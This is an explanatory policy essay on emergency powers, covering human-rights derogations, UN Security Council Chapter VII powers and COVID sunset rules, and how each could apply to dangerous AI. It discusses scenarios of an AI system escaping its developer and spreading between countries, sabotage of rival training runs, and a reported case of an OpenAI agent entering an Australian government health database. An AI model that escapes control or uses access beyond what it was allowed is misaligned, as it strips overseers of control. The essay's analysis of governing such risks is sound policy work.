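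Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He has some grounds for suspicion. Large laboratories can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. When Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators and shared checkpoints in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. They might have done so to keep out new competitors or because they were frightened of what their companies were building.

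The plan would also restrict Anthropic. The waiting period would most burden whichever company had the strongest model, and Congress could exempt smaller developers with thresholds like those in the AI Kill Switch Act. Sacks's objection is a good reason to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators or writing the thresholds, but a weaker reason for the government to keep the methods it used in June, which Sacks defended. A confidential letter to one company, prompted by a report from another, leaves more room for favouritism than a published rule that applies to every large developer.

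## Suspending human rights obligations in an emergency

Emergency measures can violate a country's treaties as well as its own laws. Two of the main human rights treaties, the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), let a government derogate in a crisis, which means formally and temporarily suspending some of its treaty duties. Article 15 of the Convention and Article 4 of the Covenant set nearly identical conditions. A government that meets them may, for example, hold suspects for longer than the treaty normally allows.

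### The conditions

A government may derogate only during a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". Each measure must be strictly required by the situation and consistent with the state's other duties under international law, such as rules protecting civilians in wartime. Under the Covenant, the government must also officially proclaim the emergency, and its measures must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

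The government must notify the other states, explain what it is doing and why, and report when the measures end. Notices go to the UN secretary-general under the Covenant and to the head of the Council of Europe under the Convention. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a notice sent 12 days after the measures took effect was soon enough, but one sent after three months was too late.

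No emergency allows a state to suspend the bans on torture, slavery and punishment for acts that were not crimes when committed. Both treaties also bar suspending the right to life, although the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant's list is longer and includes freedom of thought and religion.

The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, considers that list incomplete. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) says that no emergency can justify taking hostages, detaining people secretly or abandoning the presumption of innocence, and that detainees must always be able to ask a court whether their detention is lawful. This goes beyond the text of the treaty, whose drafters left fair trials off the list. The Committee reasons that the listed rights need courts to protect them, since a judge who never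 sees a prisoner is unlikely to discover that the police are torturing him.

### Ordinary limits on rights

Governments can limit many rights without declaring an emergency. A city can, for example, ban a march that would block a hospital entrance. The Human Rights Committee thinks such limits on movement and assembly are generally sufficient even in a natural disaster, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident. Because ordinary limits may already permit a measure, the European Court first asks whether the measure breaches the Convention, and examines the derogation only if it does.

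States have less room to restrict the right to liberty. Article 5 of the Convention allows detention only for the reasons it lists, such as reasonable suspicion of a crime, and a general danger to the country is not among them. This helps explain why so many of the leading cases on derogation concern detention.

A right that a state cannot suspend may still have ordinary limits. Under the Covenant, a government can never suspend freedom of religion, but it can close an unsafe temple. The ban on torture can be neither suspended nor limited.

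### How judges in Strasbourg apply the tests

In July 1957 Ireland detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), for five months without charge. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined the emergency required for suspending human rights obligations as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The court acknowledged that Irish institutions were still working more or less normally, but it accepted that there was an emergency because the IRA was a secret army, was attacking targets across the border in Northern Ireland, and had become steadily more violent. It ruled against Lawless, who could have gone free by promising to obey the law.

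The Greek case had the opposite outcome. Army officers seized power in Athens in 1967, claimed that the country faced a communist takeover, and derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before they could reach the Court. The Commission required an emergency to be actual or imminent, to affect the whole nation, to threaten the continuation of organised life, and to be too serious to handle with the limits on rights that the Convention allows in normal times. In 1969 it found that the evidence showed no such emergency. Greece left the Council of Europe, and the officers stayed in power until 1974.

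Rejections like this are unusual. The European Court of Human Rights normally gives governments a wide "margin of appreciation", or room to make their own judgment, because it considers them closer to events. It accepted Turkey's claim after the 2016 coup attempt, but in 2021 it ruled that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests in its capital threatened the life of the nation. The Greek and Armenian governments had both used emergency powers against political opponents, and deferring to a government's own account is most dangerous in such cases.

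The Court examines the measures themselves more closely, as its rulings on detention show. In 1988 it ruled that Britain had broken the Convention by detaining terrorism suspects for four days and six hours without bringing them before a judge. Britain then derogated, and in 1993 the Court accepted detention for up to seven days. Suspects in Northern Ireland could challenge their arrest in court, see a doctor, have a relative told where they were, and consult a solicitor after 48 hours.

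Zeki Aksoy had none of these protections. Turkish police arrested him in November 1992 on suspicion of helping the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and held him for at least 14 days. They stripped him, tied his arms behind his back and hung him by them, which paralysed both arms for some time. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the Court accepted that PKK violence had created an emergency in the south-east, but found that this did not justify holding anyone for 14 days without a judge. Turkey cited the size of the region and the PKK's foreign support, but did not explain in detail why either made it impracticable to involve a judge. The Court also found that the police had tortured Aksoy, which no derogation could excuse.

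Aksoy said that the worst torture came on his third and fourth days in custody, and that the police then kept him until his injuries had healed. If so, a seven-day limit alone would not have protected him, but a visit from a lawyer or doctor after 48 hours might have.

### The Belmarsh detainees

In 1996 the European Court ruled that Britain could not deport anyone to a country where they faced a real risk of torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government said it could neither deport nor prosecute some foreign terrorism suspects. Parliament let the home secretary detain them indefinitely without charge, and Britain derogated from the right to liberty. None of the other 44 members of the Council of Europe derogated. Nine detainees, many of them held in London's Belmarsh prison, challenged the law.

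No such attack had happened in Britain, and in October 2001 a minister had told Parliament that no immediate intelligence pointed to a specific threat. The detainees argued that the danger was therefore not imminent. The attorney general replied that al-Qaeda had shown itself able and willing to commit an atrocity and might do so at any time without warning. He said that a government need not wait for a disaster before trying to prevent it.

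In *A & Ors v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, did so "not without misgiving". He thought the specialist tribunal that heard the evidence had made no legal error. He also reasoned that if Ireland could declare an emergency in 1957, Britain could hardly be wrong to do so after September 2001. He considered predicting what people around the world might do a political judgment, and thought ministers who were unsure had a duty to err on the side of caution.

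His use of *Lawless* is the least convincing part of his reasoning. He doubted that Ireland's situation in 1957 clearly had the features of a national emergency, so he was relying on one generous ruling to justify another. Lord Scott had "very great doubt" that the threat endangered the life of the nation and recalled the faulty intelligence before the Iraq war, but he gave the government the benefit of the doubt.

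Lord Hope thought the threat of an attack was already an emergency, although an attack was not yet imminent. The government therefore had to show that its measures were necessary to deal with the threat as it stood, and could not rely on what an actual attack might require.

Lord Hoffmann alone denied that there was an emergency. He accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots, and disagreed about what threatens the life of a nation rather than about imminence. He thought that a nation's life consists of its institutions and values, which outlast the people living at any one time. Nazi Germany had threatened to destroy Britain's institutions and values, but he thought al-Qaeda could not, however many people it killed. He wrote that the real threat "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

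Lord Hoffmann's test is close to Walzer's idea that a supreme emergency endangers a community's continued existence. The test prevents governments from treating every terrible crime as a threat to the nation. But it also implies that an attack killing tens of thousands might not be an emergency if Parliament and the courts survived, which would be hard to defend to the public. A disaster that killed most of the population would meet the test, because those institutions would not survive either.

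The detainees won by eight votes to one, because most of the judges found that the law was not strictly required and discriminated against foreigners. It did not apply to British citizens, who made up nearly half of those the authorities suspected of involvement in international terrorism. It also let foreign suspects leave for any country that would take them, including France, where they could have continued plotting. Milder measures were also available. One detainee had already gone home on bail with an electronic tag, no computer or mobile phone, and five required calls a day to a security company.

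The judges cancelled the derogation order, but they could not strike down an act of Parliament or free anyone. By the time Parliament replaced the law in March 2005, some of the men had been detained for about three years and three months. The new act allowed "control orders", which restricted the movements and contacts of suspects of any nationality.

That July, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Three of the four bombers were born in Britain, so a power to detain foreigners would not have stopped them. When the case reached Strasbourg as *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the judges accepted that there was an emergency but agreed with the House of Lords that the detention was disproportionate. They also held that the requirement of imminence does not oblige a state to wait for disaster to strike before it acts. They would judge the danger mainly on what the government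 knew when it derogated, but they could also consider later information, and they took note of the bombings. By the same reasoning, years without an attack should count against a government's claim that it faces an emergency.

### Dangers that have never happened

Under these rulings, a European government can derogate before it suffers any harm. But al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States three months before Britain derogated, and the attorney general relied on that record. A government that feared an AI catastrophe would have no such precedent and would have to rely on forecasts, small incidents and tests.

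The Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drew up in the 1980s to interpret the Covenant, would probably rule this out. They say that a state may not derogate "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". But the Principles aren't binding, and the European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive. If a government had serious evidence and the support of its parliament, the court might well accept that an emergency existed, but the government would have much more trouble justifying severe measures.

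Lord Hope's distinction suggests that a government that feared an AI might one day escape control could not detain engineers on the ground that an actual escape would justify detaining them. He also recognised that when an attack comes without warning, there may never be a point at which anyone can call it imminent. The same could be true of a loss of control.

A government could take most actions against an AI company without derogation. The Covenant does not protect property, and the Convention lets states control its use in the general interest. Derogation would matter more if a government wanted to hold people without charge. The treaties would do little to restrain the two countries that lead in AI. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its courts could not apply the main articles directly, and China has signed but never ratified it.

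### Which governments derogate, and what follows

In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss used worldwide data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007 to explain why governments derogate. They argue that derogating helps leaders who are unsure of their political position at home. It gives them time and legal room to respond, and lets them signal to voters, courts and interest groups that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. According to a later study, *Pandemic Pass?*, they found that democracies were the most likely to derogate, but derogations during COVID-19 did not fit this pattern.

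The finding makes sense if leaders derogate mainly to send a message to people who can punish them. A dictator who fears neither elections nor judges gains little from notifying anyone. The Human Rights Committee complained in 2001 that some states had not reported their emergencies, and that it sometimes learned of one only by chance. A list of derogations is therefore a poor guide to where the worst abuses happen. The finding also doesn't show whether democratic leaders derogate because they want legal cover or because they take the treaty seriously.

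*Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) examines how governments behaved during derogations from the Covenant. Democracies' respect for rights did not change significantly. Autocracies committed more violations, including of rights that no state may suspend, so the rules seem to protect people least in the countries where they are most at risk.

Ukraine has used the procedure during a war. It derogated in 2015 over the fighting in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and again after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The second notice covered privacy, free expression, assembly, movement, property and elections, among other rights. Ukraine shortened the list in 2024, while the war continued. The invasion would count as an emergency even by Lord Hoffmann's standard, and the notices let outsiders see which rights the government had suspended and which it had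 restored. But judges do not always examine derogations. In a 2017 case about the earlier fighting, the European Court of Human Rights declined to assess Ukraine's derogation because neither side had asked it to.

Greene (2020), a legal scholar, argues that governments should derogate openly when they need exceptional powers. He fears that if they rely instead on the limits on rights that the law ordinarily allows, courts will stretch those limits to fit the crisis and the exceptional powers will become normal. Justice Robert Jackson had a similar worry about *Korematsu*.

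France's experience shows that derogating does not remove this danger. France derogated after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then used its emergency powers to impose home curfews on people it suspected of planning violence at a climate summit. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* lists a case about these curfews among the court's recent rulings. The derogation was public and ended, as the treaty requires, but when the emergency ended in 2017, a new law kept versions of several of the powers.

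Derogation worked better in the Belmarsh case. Because the British government had stated what the emergency was, the judges could compare the law with that danger and see that it did not fit. This depended on judges willing to rule against ministers and a Parliament willing to respond. A government that controls both, as the Greek officers did, can make repression look legal with little more than a notice to the Council of Europe.

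## The UN Security Council's power over threats to the peace

The UN Security Council can impose new duties on every country, and it can authorise war. It gets these powers from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that serve two-year terms.

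### How Chapter VII works

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can adopt enforcement measures only after finding that peace is under threat or has broken down, or that a country has committed aggression, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* explains. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report, calls the Council's findings under Article 39 fundamentally political rather than strictly legal.

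Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can use Article 41 to order measures that don't involve force, such as cutting off a country's trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If it thinks these would be inadequate, it can authorise military action under Article 42. The Council has no army because member states never made the agreements to supply one, so it authorises willing states to fight. In November 1990, it allowed states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

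Member states must carry out the Council's decisions even if another treaty says otherwise. The Charter normally bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

A Council decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Council both declares the emergency and chooses the powers, and no court has general authority to overturn what it does. This comes close to Schmitt's idea of a sovereign, except that any permanent member can block a decision and the Council relies on others to enforce it.

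Chapter VII also sets no general time limit on the Council's measures. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and most of the sanctions stayed in force until May 2003. The legal scholar David Caron called this power to block the end of a measure the "reverse veto". Article 48 of the Weimar constitution had a similar defect, since a decree stood until a majority of the Reichstag voted to repeal it. Under Chapter VII, however, a single permanent member can keep an open-ended measure in force. The Council has since put end dates on some sanctions. Its arms embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia, for example, expired in May 2001 after 12 months.

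### From particular crises to general rules

The Charter's drafters were thinking mainly of one state attacking another. The Council gradually expanded the idea of a threat to the peace to include events inside a country, such as white minority rule in Rhodesia in 1966 and famine and civil war in Somalia in 1992. Each decision still concerned a particular place and a crisis that might end.

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 11 September attacks on the United States. It declared that any act of international terrorism is a threat to the peace. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter, and it set up a committee to check that states complied. The resolution did not define terrorism or set an end date. In September 2026 the Council met to mark 25 years since the attacks, and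 Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) credits the resolution with building the Council's counter-terrorism machinery.

Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist finance that only four states had ratified. The small number of ratifications helps explain why the Council began making general rules. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and persuading them to join can take decades, whereas a resolution binds all states as soon as the Council adopts it. The permanent members all feared terrorists, so none had a reason to use its veto.

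The Council did the same in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, so the resolution required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. India warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, had similar doubts but voted in favour.

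In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, which had more than 130 sponsors, the Council found that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. The resolution shows that the Council can find a threat where there is no enemy, as in Sandin's example of the farmers and the flu. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, under which it can compel states to act or authorize force, and it mostly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions.

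### Critics, courts and the sanctions lists

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, argues that Resolution 1373 created an international state of emergency. In her account, national leaders who wanted wider powers could say the UN required them, which made it harder for legislatures to refuse. The Council had not defined terrorism, so each government could choose a definition that suited it. The committee's first chairman, the British diplomat Jeremy Greenstock, said in January 2002 that monitoring compliance with human rights law was outside its mandate. A year later, the Council told states that their measures against terrorism must comply with that law. Scheppele's argument is strongest for countries that would otherwise have done little. Britain and the United States would probably have passed severe laws without the resolution.

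In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the German political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that whether an organisation's emergency powers become permanent or shrink depends on how well its supporters can defend them as proportionate against its critics. The duty the Council imposed on states to criminalise terrorist finance survived such criticism, but its blacklist of people linked to al-Qaeda was changed.

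A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list. Any state could propose a name, and once a person was listed, governments everywhere had to freeze that person's assets. All 15 members had to agree to remove a name. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence, and the UN had no court or independent body to which he could appeal.

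Kadi challenged the EU's regulation instead. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled it as far as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct these faults. The European Commission sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. He sued a second time, and in July 2013 the court ruled that the listing required adequate evidence for at least one of the reasons, and that there was no such evidence for any of them.

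The judges reviewed only the EU's own law and claimed no power over the Security Council, but their ruling meant that European governments could not obey both the Council and their courts. That gave the Council a reason to change its procedure. In December 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. From 2011, if the ombudsperson recommended removing a name, it came off after 60 days unless all the committee's members agreed to keep it or one of them referred the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, 11 years after listing him and before his second victory in court.

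The ombudsperson can see secret evidence only if a government agrees to share it, and has no authority over the Council's other sanctions lists. Kadi's case is still the best example of outsiders limiting a Chapter VII power. Kadi was wealthy and had good lawyers, but the case still took more than a decade. He won because the EU had turned the Council's decision into a law that judges could review.

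### How the Council could act on AI

The Charter's broad wording would let the Council respond to AI without an amendment, for example if an AI system escaped from its developer and began spreading between computers in many countries.

| Charter article | What the Council may do | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Find a threat to the peace | Declare that the system, or a project to build one like it, is a threat |
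| 40 | Call for provisional measures | Ask a state to suspend training while inspectors investigate |
| 41 | Order measures without force | Make every state block the system's traffic or stop selling chips to a project |
| 42 | Authorise force | Let willing states destroy a project's data centres |

Article 41 mentions interrupting "other means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that this could support measures against digital networks. The study finds Article 42 harder to apply because it refers to air, sea and land forces, although some lawyers read it broadly enough to include cyber operations.

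Resolution 1540 would be a useful model for preventing misuse, since the Council could order every state to criminalise helping anyone build a biological weapon with AI. A general rule against dangerous training would be much harder to write, because a biological weapon has no legitimate use, while the same data centre can train a medical model and a dangerous one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University, says that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". It lists the Council's lack of regular access to technical experts as a separate gap. Without such experts, the members would depend on what the developer's government chose to tell them.

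How quickly the Council acted would depend more on politics than on procedure. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, but took nearly six weeks to act on Ebola after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency.

### Meetings on AI and the problem of the veto

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States organised another in December 2024, and South Korea a third in September 2025, where members disagreed over whether AI governance should be centralised or left to individual countries, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Informal meetings covered subjects such as disinformation.

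These discussions produced very little, and the Council has adopted no resolution requiring any state to control AI. In October 2024 it agreed a statement, written by Switzerland, promising to consider scientific advances more systematically, but this concerned science and technology in general (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI, which the other 11 members did not join. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the joint statement took no position on how to govern AI, and describes this ambiguity as a way to keep discussion going.

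On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, who told the ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Because an American company's system had entered another state's computers, it is harder to treat such incidents as purely domestic.

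France argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Russia also wanted states to decide on their own controls, as Shang and Tan reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). China's ambassador called for more cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. But when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures that month, neither China nor the United States supported them (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

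The United States and China are home to the leading developers, and each can veto any measure against its own companies. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but this rule does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council could therefore act against a dangerous project in a country without a veto or a powerful ally, but not against the projects most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

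The veto would matter less if a government hosting an AI system had lost control of it and wanted help. The United States, for example, would have strong reason to vote for a resolution directing other states to block an escaped American model. The veto would be a serious obstacle if the host government wanted the project to continue and others thought it too dangerous. Rivalry could also delay a measure that everyone needs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a dispute between the United States and China over mentioning the World Health Organization helped delay the Council's first resolution on the pandemic until July 2020.

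The General Assembly can discuss a vetoed measure and recommend action, but it cannot compel anyone to act. Narrower agreements look more promising. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested beginning with rules that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Later that week President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to continue talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing serious security incidents (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026). In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the Council for more, including independent oversight and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The channel is far less than he wanted, but it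 includes the two governments whose consent matters most.

### The strike on Osirak

A state that expects the Council to fail may act alone. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Israel said Iraq would use the reactor to make atomic bombs, and that the strike had to come before the reactor began operating because a later attack could spread radiation over the city.

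The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Iraq had not launched one. It had also accepted international inspections, which Israel had not done for its own main reactor. Twelve days after Israel's strike, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, strongly condemning it as a clear violation of the Charter and declaring Iraq entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution but would not have accepted punishment of Israel. The Council adopted no resolution when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

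In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which inspectors could visit. A 2011 study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, which used Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the strike and began a secret one afterwards. If she is right, the strike encouraged weapons work that inspectors could not see. Israel's defenders point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

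### Bombing data centres

In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky argued for airstrikes on rogue data centres. He wanted a worldwide halt to training, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wanted states to track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and should even accept some risk of nuclear war. He later stressed that he meant states using force to uphold an agreement, not attacks by individuals.

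A treaty cannot make such a strike lawful, because it does not bind countries that refuse to sign. The attackers would need the Council's permission or a claim of self-defence, and Israel's claim failed in 1981 even though the danger it cited was much more familiar. Critics also objected that Yudkowsky would risk a well-understood catastrophe to prevent a speculative one. He answers that some people would survive a nuclear war, but nobody would survive a superintelligent AI. His argument works only for those who share his near-certainty that building such an AI would kill everyone, since a modest risk of extinction might not justify a serious risk of nuclear war.

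A data centre is also easier to replace than a reactor. Engineers can copy a model's weights to another country within hours, and may be able to divide its training among several sites. Like the attack on Osirak, a strike would have to come early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different use of force in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project rather than wait to see whether it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from trying. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

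The sabotage would escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then to attacking the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and to bombing them only if all this failed. To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other what would provoke a response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They present the arrangement largely as a description of what rival powers would do anyway, so states wouldn't have to agree to a treaty first.

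Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a state may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, or which advance should count as crossing the threshold. It also cannot be sure that sabotage would cause more than a short delay. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has often worked with vague thresholds, and that a state need only believe its rivals might act.

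The difference in timing is harder to answer. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that can still retaliate after an attack has time to wait, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes, so states have a reason to act early on doubtful evidence. The proposal also requires each side to leave its data centres vulnerable, though both will want to protect them from thieves and terrorists.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009, slowed Iran's uranium enrichment for a time, but Iran replaced the machines and later expanded the programme. Iran has written to the Council about the attack, which it blames on Israel with American support. Security Council Report finds that states complaining of cyberattacks rarely ask for a finding under Article 39. If Iran had asked for one, the United States would have vetoed it. Any country that accused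 a permanent member of sabotaging its AI would also face a veto.

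## How COVID-19 emergency powers were ended

In spring 2020, governments around the world took emergency powers against the same danger within a few weeks of each other, which makes the pandemic an unusually good case for studying how such powers end. Britain, the United States and Hungary set very different limits on theirs.

| Power | Limit on paper | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Two years, with a vote every six months | The date, in March 2022 |
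| England's lockdown rules | Parliament's approval, usually after the rules took effect | Ministers, who lifted the last of them in February 2022 |
| US national emergency | One year, unless the president renewed it | A vote of Congress, in April 2023 |
| US public health emergency | 90 days, unless the health secretary renewed it | The secretary, who let it lapse in May 2023 |
| Hungary's first emergency | None | The government, at parliament's request, in June 2020 |
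| Hungary's later emergencies | 90 days at first, later 180, all renewable | An election and then a date, in May 2026 |

### Britain

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 with very little debate. Most of its powers were set to expire after two years. Some MPs wanted an earlier end, so ministers also agreed to a vote in the House of Commons every six months on whether to keep the powers.

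MPs kept the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and approved a third motion in October 2021. The Speaker refused to allow amendments to the first two motions. An MP who objected to one power, such as the power to detain people who might be infectious, could vote against it only by voting to end all the temporary powers. De Londras (2021) argues in *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020* that votes like this give the appearance of parliamentary control while making the consequences of refusal too serious. In the first debate, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, warned that voting the act down would undermine the measures keeping the country safe.

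The vote also concerned the wrong law. Fowler (2021), in *Coronavirus Act renewal*, reports that ministers had made only 26 of 513 pandemic regulations under the Coronavirus Act. The rules on lockdowns, face coverings and self-isolation in England rested on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act of 1984, so they would have survived even if MPs had voted the newer act down. (The Coronavirus Act mattered more in Scotland and Northern Ireland, whose governments got their lockdown powers from it.)

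Under the urgent procedure in the 1984 act, ministers could bring a rule into force and then ask Parliament to approve it within 28 days, not counting recesses. The first English lockdown became law on 26 March 2020, and MPs did not debate it until 4 May. That September, after a revolt by Conservative MPs, Hancock promised to hold votes before new national rules took effect "wherever possible". In December 2021 about 100 Conservatives voted against requiring COVID passes at large venues, and the government needed the opposition's support to win. Dissent among Conservative MPs probably restrained ministers more than the six-monthly motion did.

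The last domestic restrictions under the 1984 act ended on 24 February 2022, a month before the Coronavirus Act's sunset date. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022) gives much of the credit to booster vaccinations. On the sunset date, 17 provisions expired, including those on sick pay and the emergency registration of nurses. Ministers extended a few others, including those on remote court hearings and inquests without a jury, for up to six months while Parliament wrote them into ordinary law.

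Fowler still defends the idea of a renewal vote, because MPs have no say over whether most other powers continue. The government also had to report on the act every two months, which made it awkward to keep unused powers. By October 2021 it had dropped 13 provisions. The sunset worked as intended for the powers it covered, but the 1984 act has no sunset, and ministers can use it again.

### The United States

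The United States had two federal emergencies at once. The health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency in January 2020, and President Donald Trump declared a national emergency in March under the National Emergencies Act. These declarations mostly released money and relaxed rules for hospitals and insurers. Governors and local officials issued the stay-at-home orders under state law.

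President Joe Biden said on television in September 2022 that the pandemic was over, but the public health emergency and the national emergency both continued for months. By then people depended on them. While the public health emergency lasted, states received extra money for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, provided they removed almost nobody from it. Congress gave this funding arrangement a separate end date in December 2022, which made the emergency easier to end. The White House then announced that both emergencies would end on 11 May 2023. Congress voted to end the national emergency sooner. Biden signed the resolution on 10 April, although his administration had opposed it, and the national emergency ended a month early after more than three years.

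The most disputed federal power was the hardest to end. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a 1944 public health law to let border officers expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims. Officers carried out about 2.8 million expulsions, many of them repeat expulsions of the same people. In April 2022 the CDC announced that the policy was no longer necessary and would end in May. The CDC had started the policy without consulting the public, but when a group of states sued, a federal judge in Louisiana kept it in force because the CDC had not consulted the public before ending it.

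In November another federal judge ruled the expulsions unlawful, but the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep them going while it considered whether the states could join the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The expulsions stopped on 11 May 2023, when the public health emergency to which the CDC had tied them ended. The courts had prolonged an emergency power for a year after the agency that created it tried to give it up. But they cut other powers short, as in August 2021, when the Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions that the CDC had based on the same 1944 law.

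State legislatures responded by limiting their governors. In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters approved constitutional amendments under which a governor's emergency lasts 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature ended the state's COVID emergency the next month. Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days, and Michigan repealed a 1945 law that its governor had relied on until the state's supreme court struck it down. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened officials' authority to protect public health by September 2021. Some of these laws require a legislature to share responsibility for a long emergency, which is reasonable. Others forbid particular measures, such as mask rules, and will apply in the next epidemic even if it differs from COVID-19.

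### Hungary

Hungary's constitution allowed the government to declare a "state of danger" and issue emergency decrees, but each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to keep it. In March 2020 the party of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used its two-thirds majority to remove this check. *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* let the government override other laws and keep its decrees, including ones it had not yet written, until the state of danger ended, which only the government could decide. Parliament could withdraw its permission for the decrees, but Orbán's party controlled parliament.

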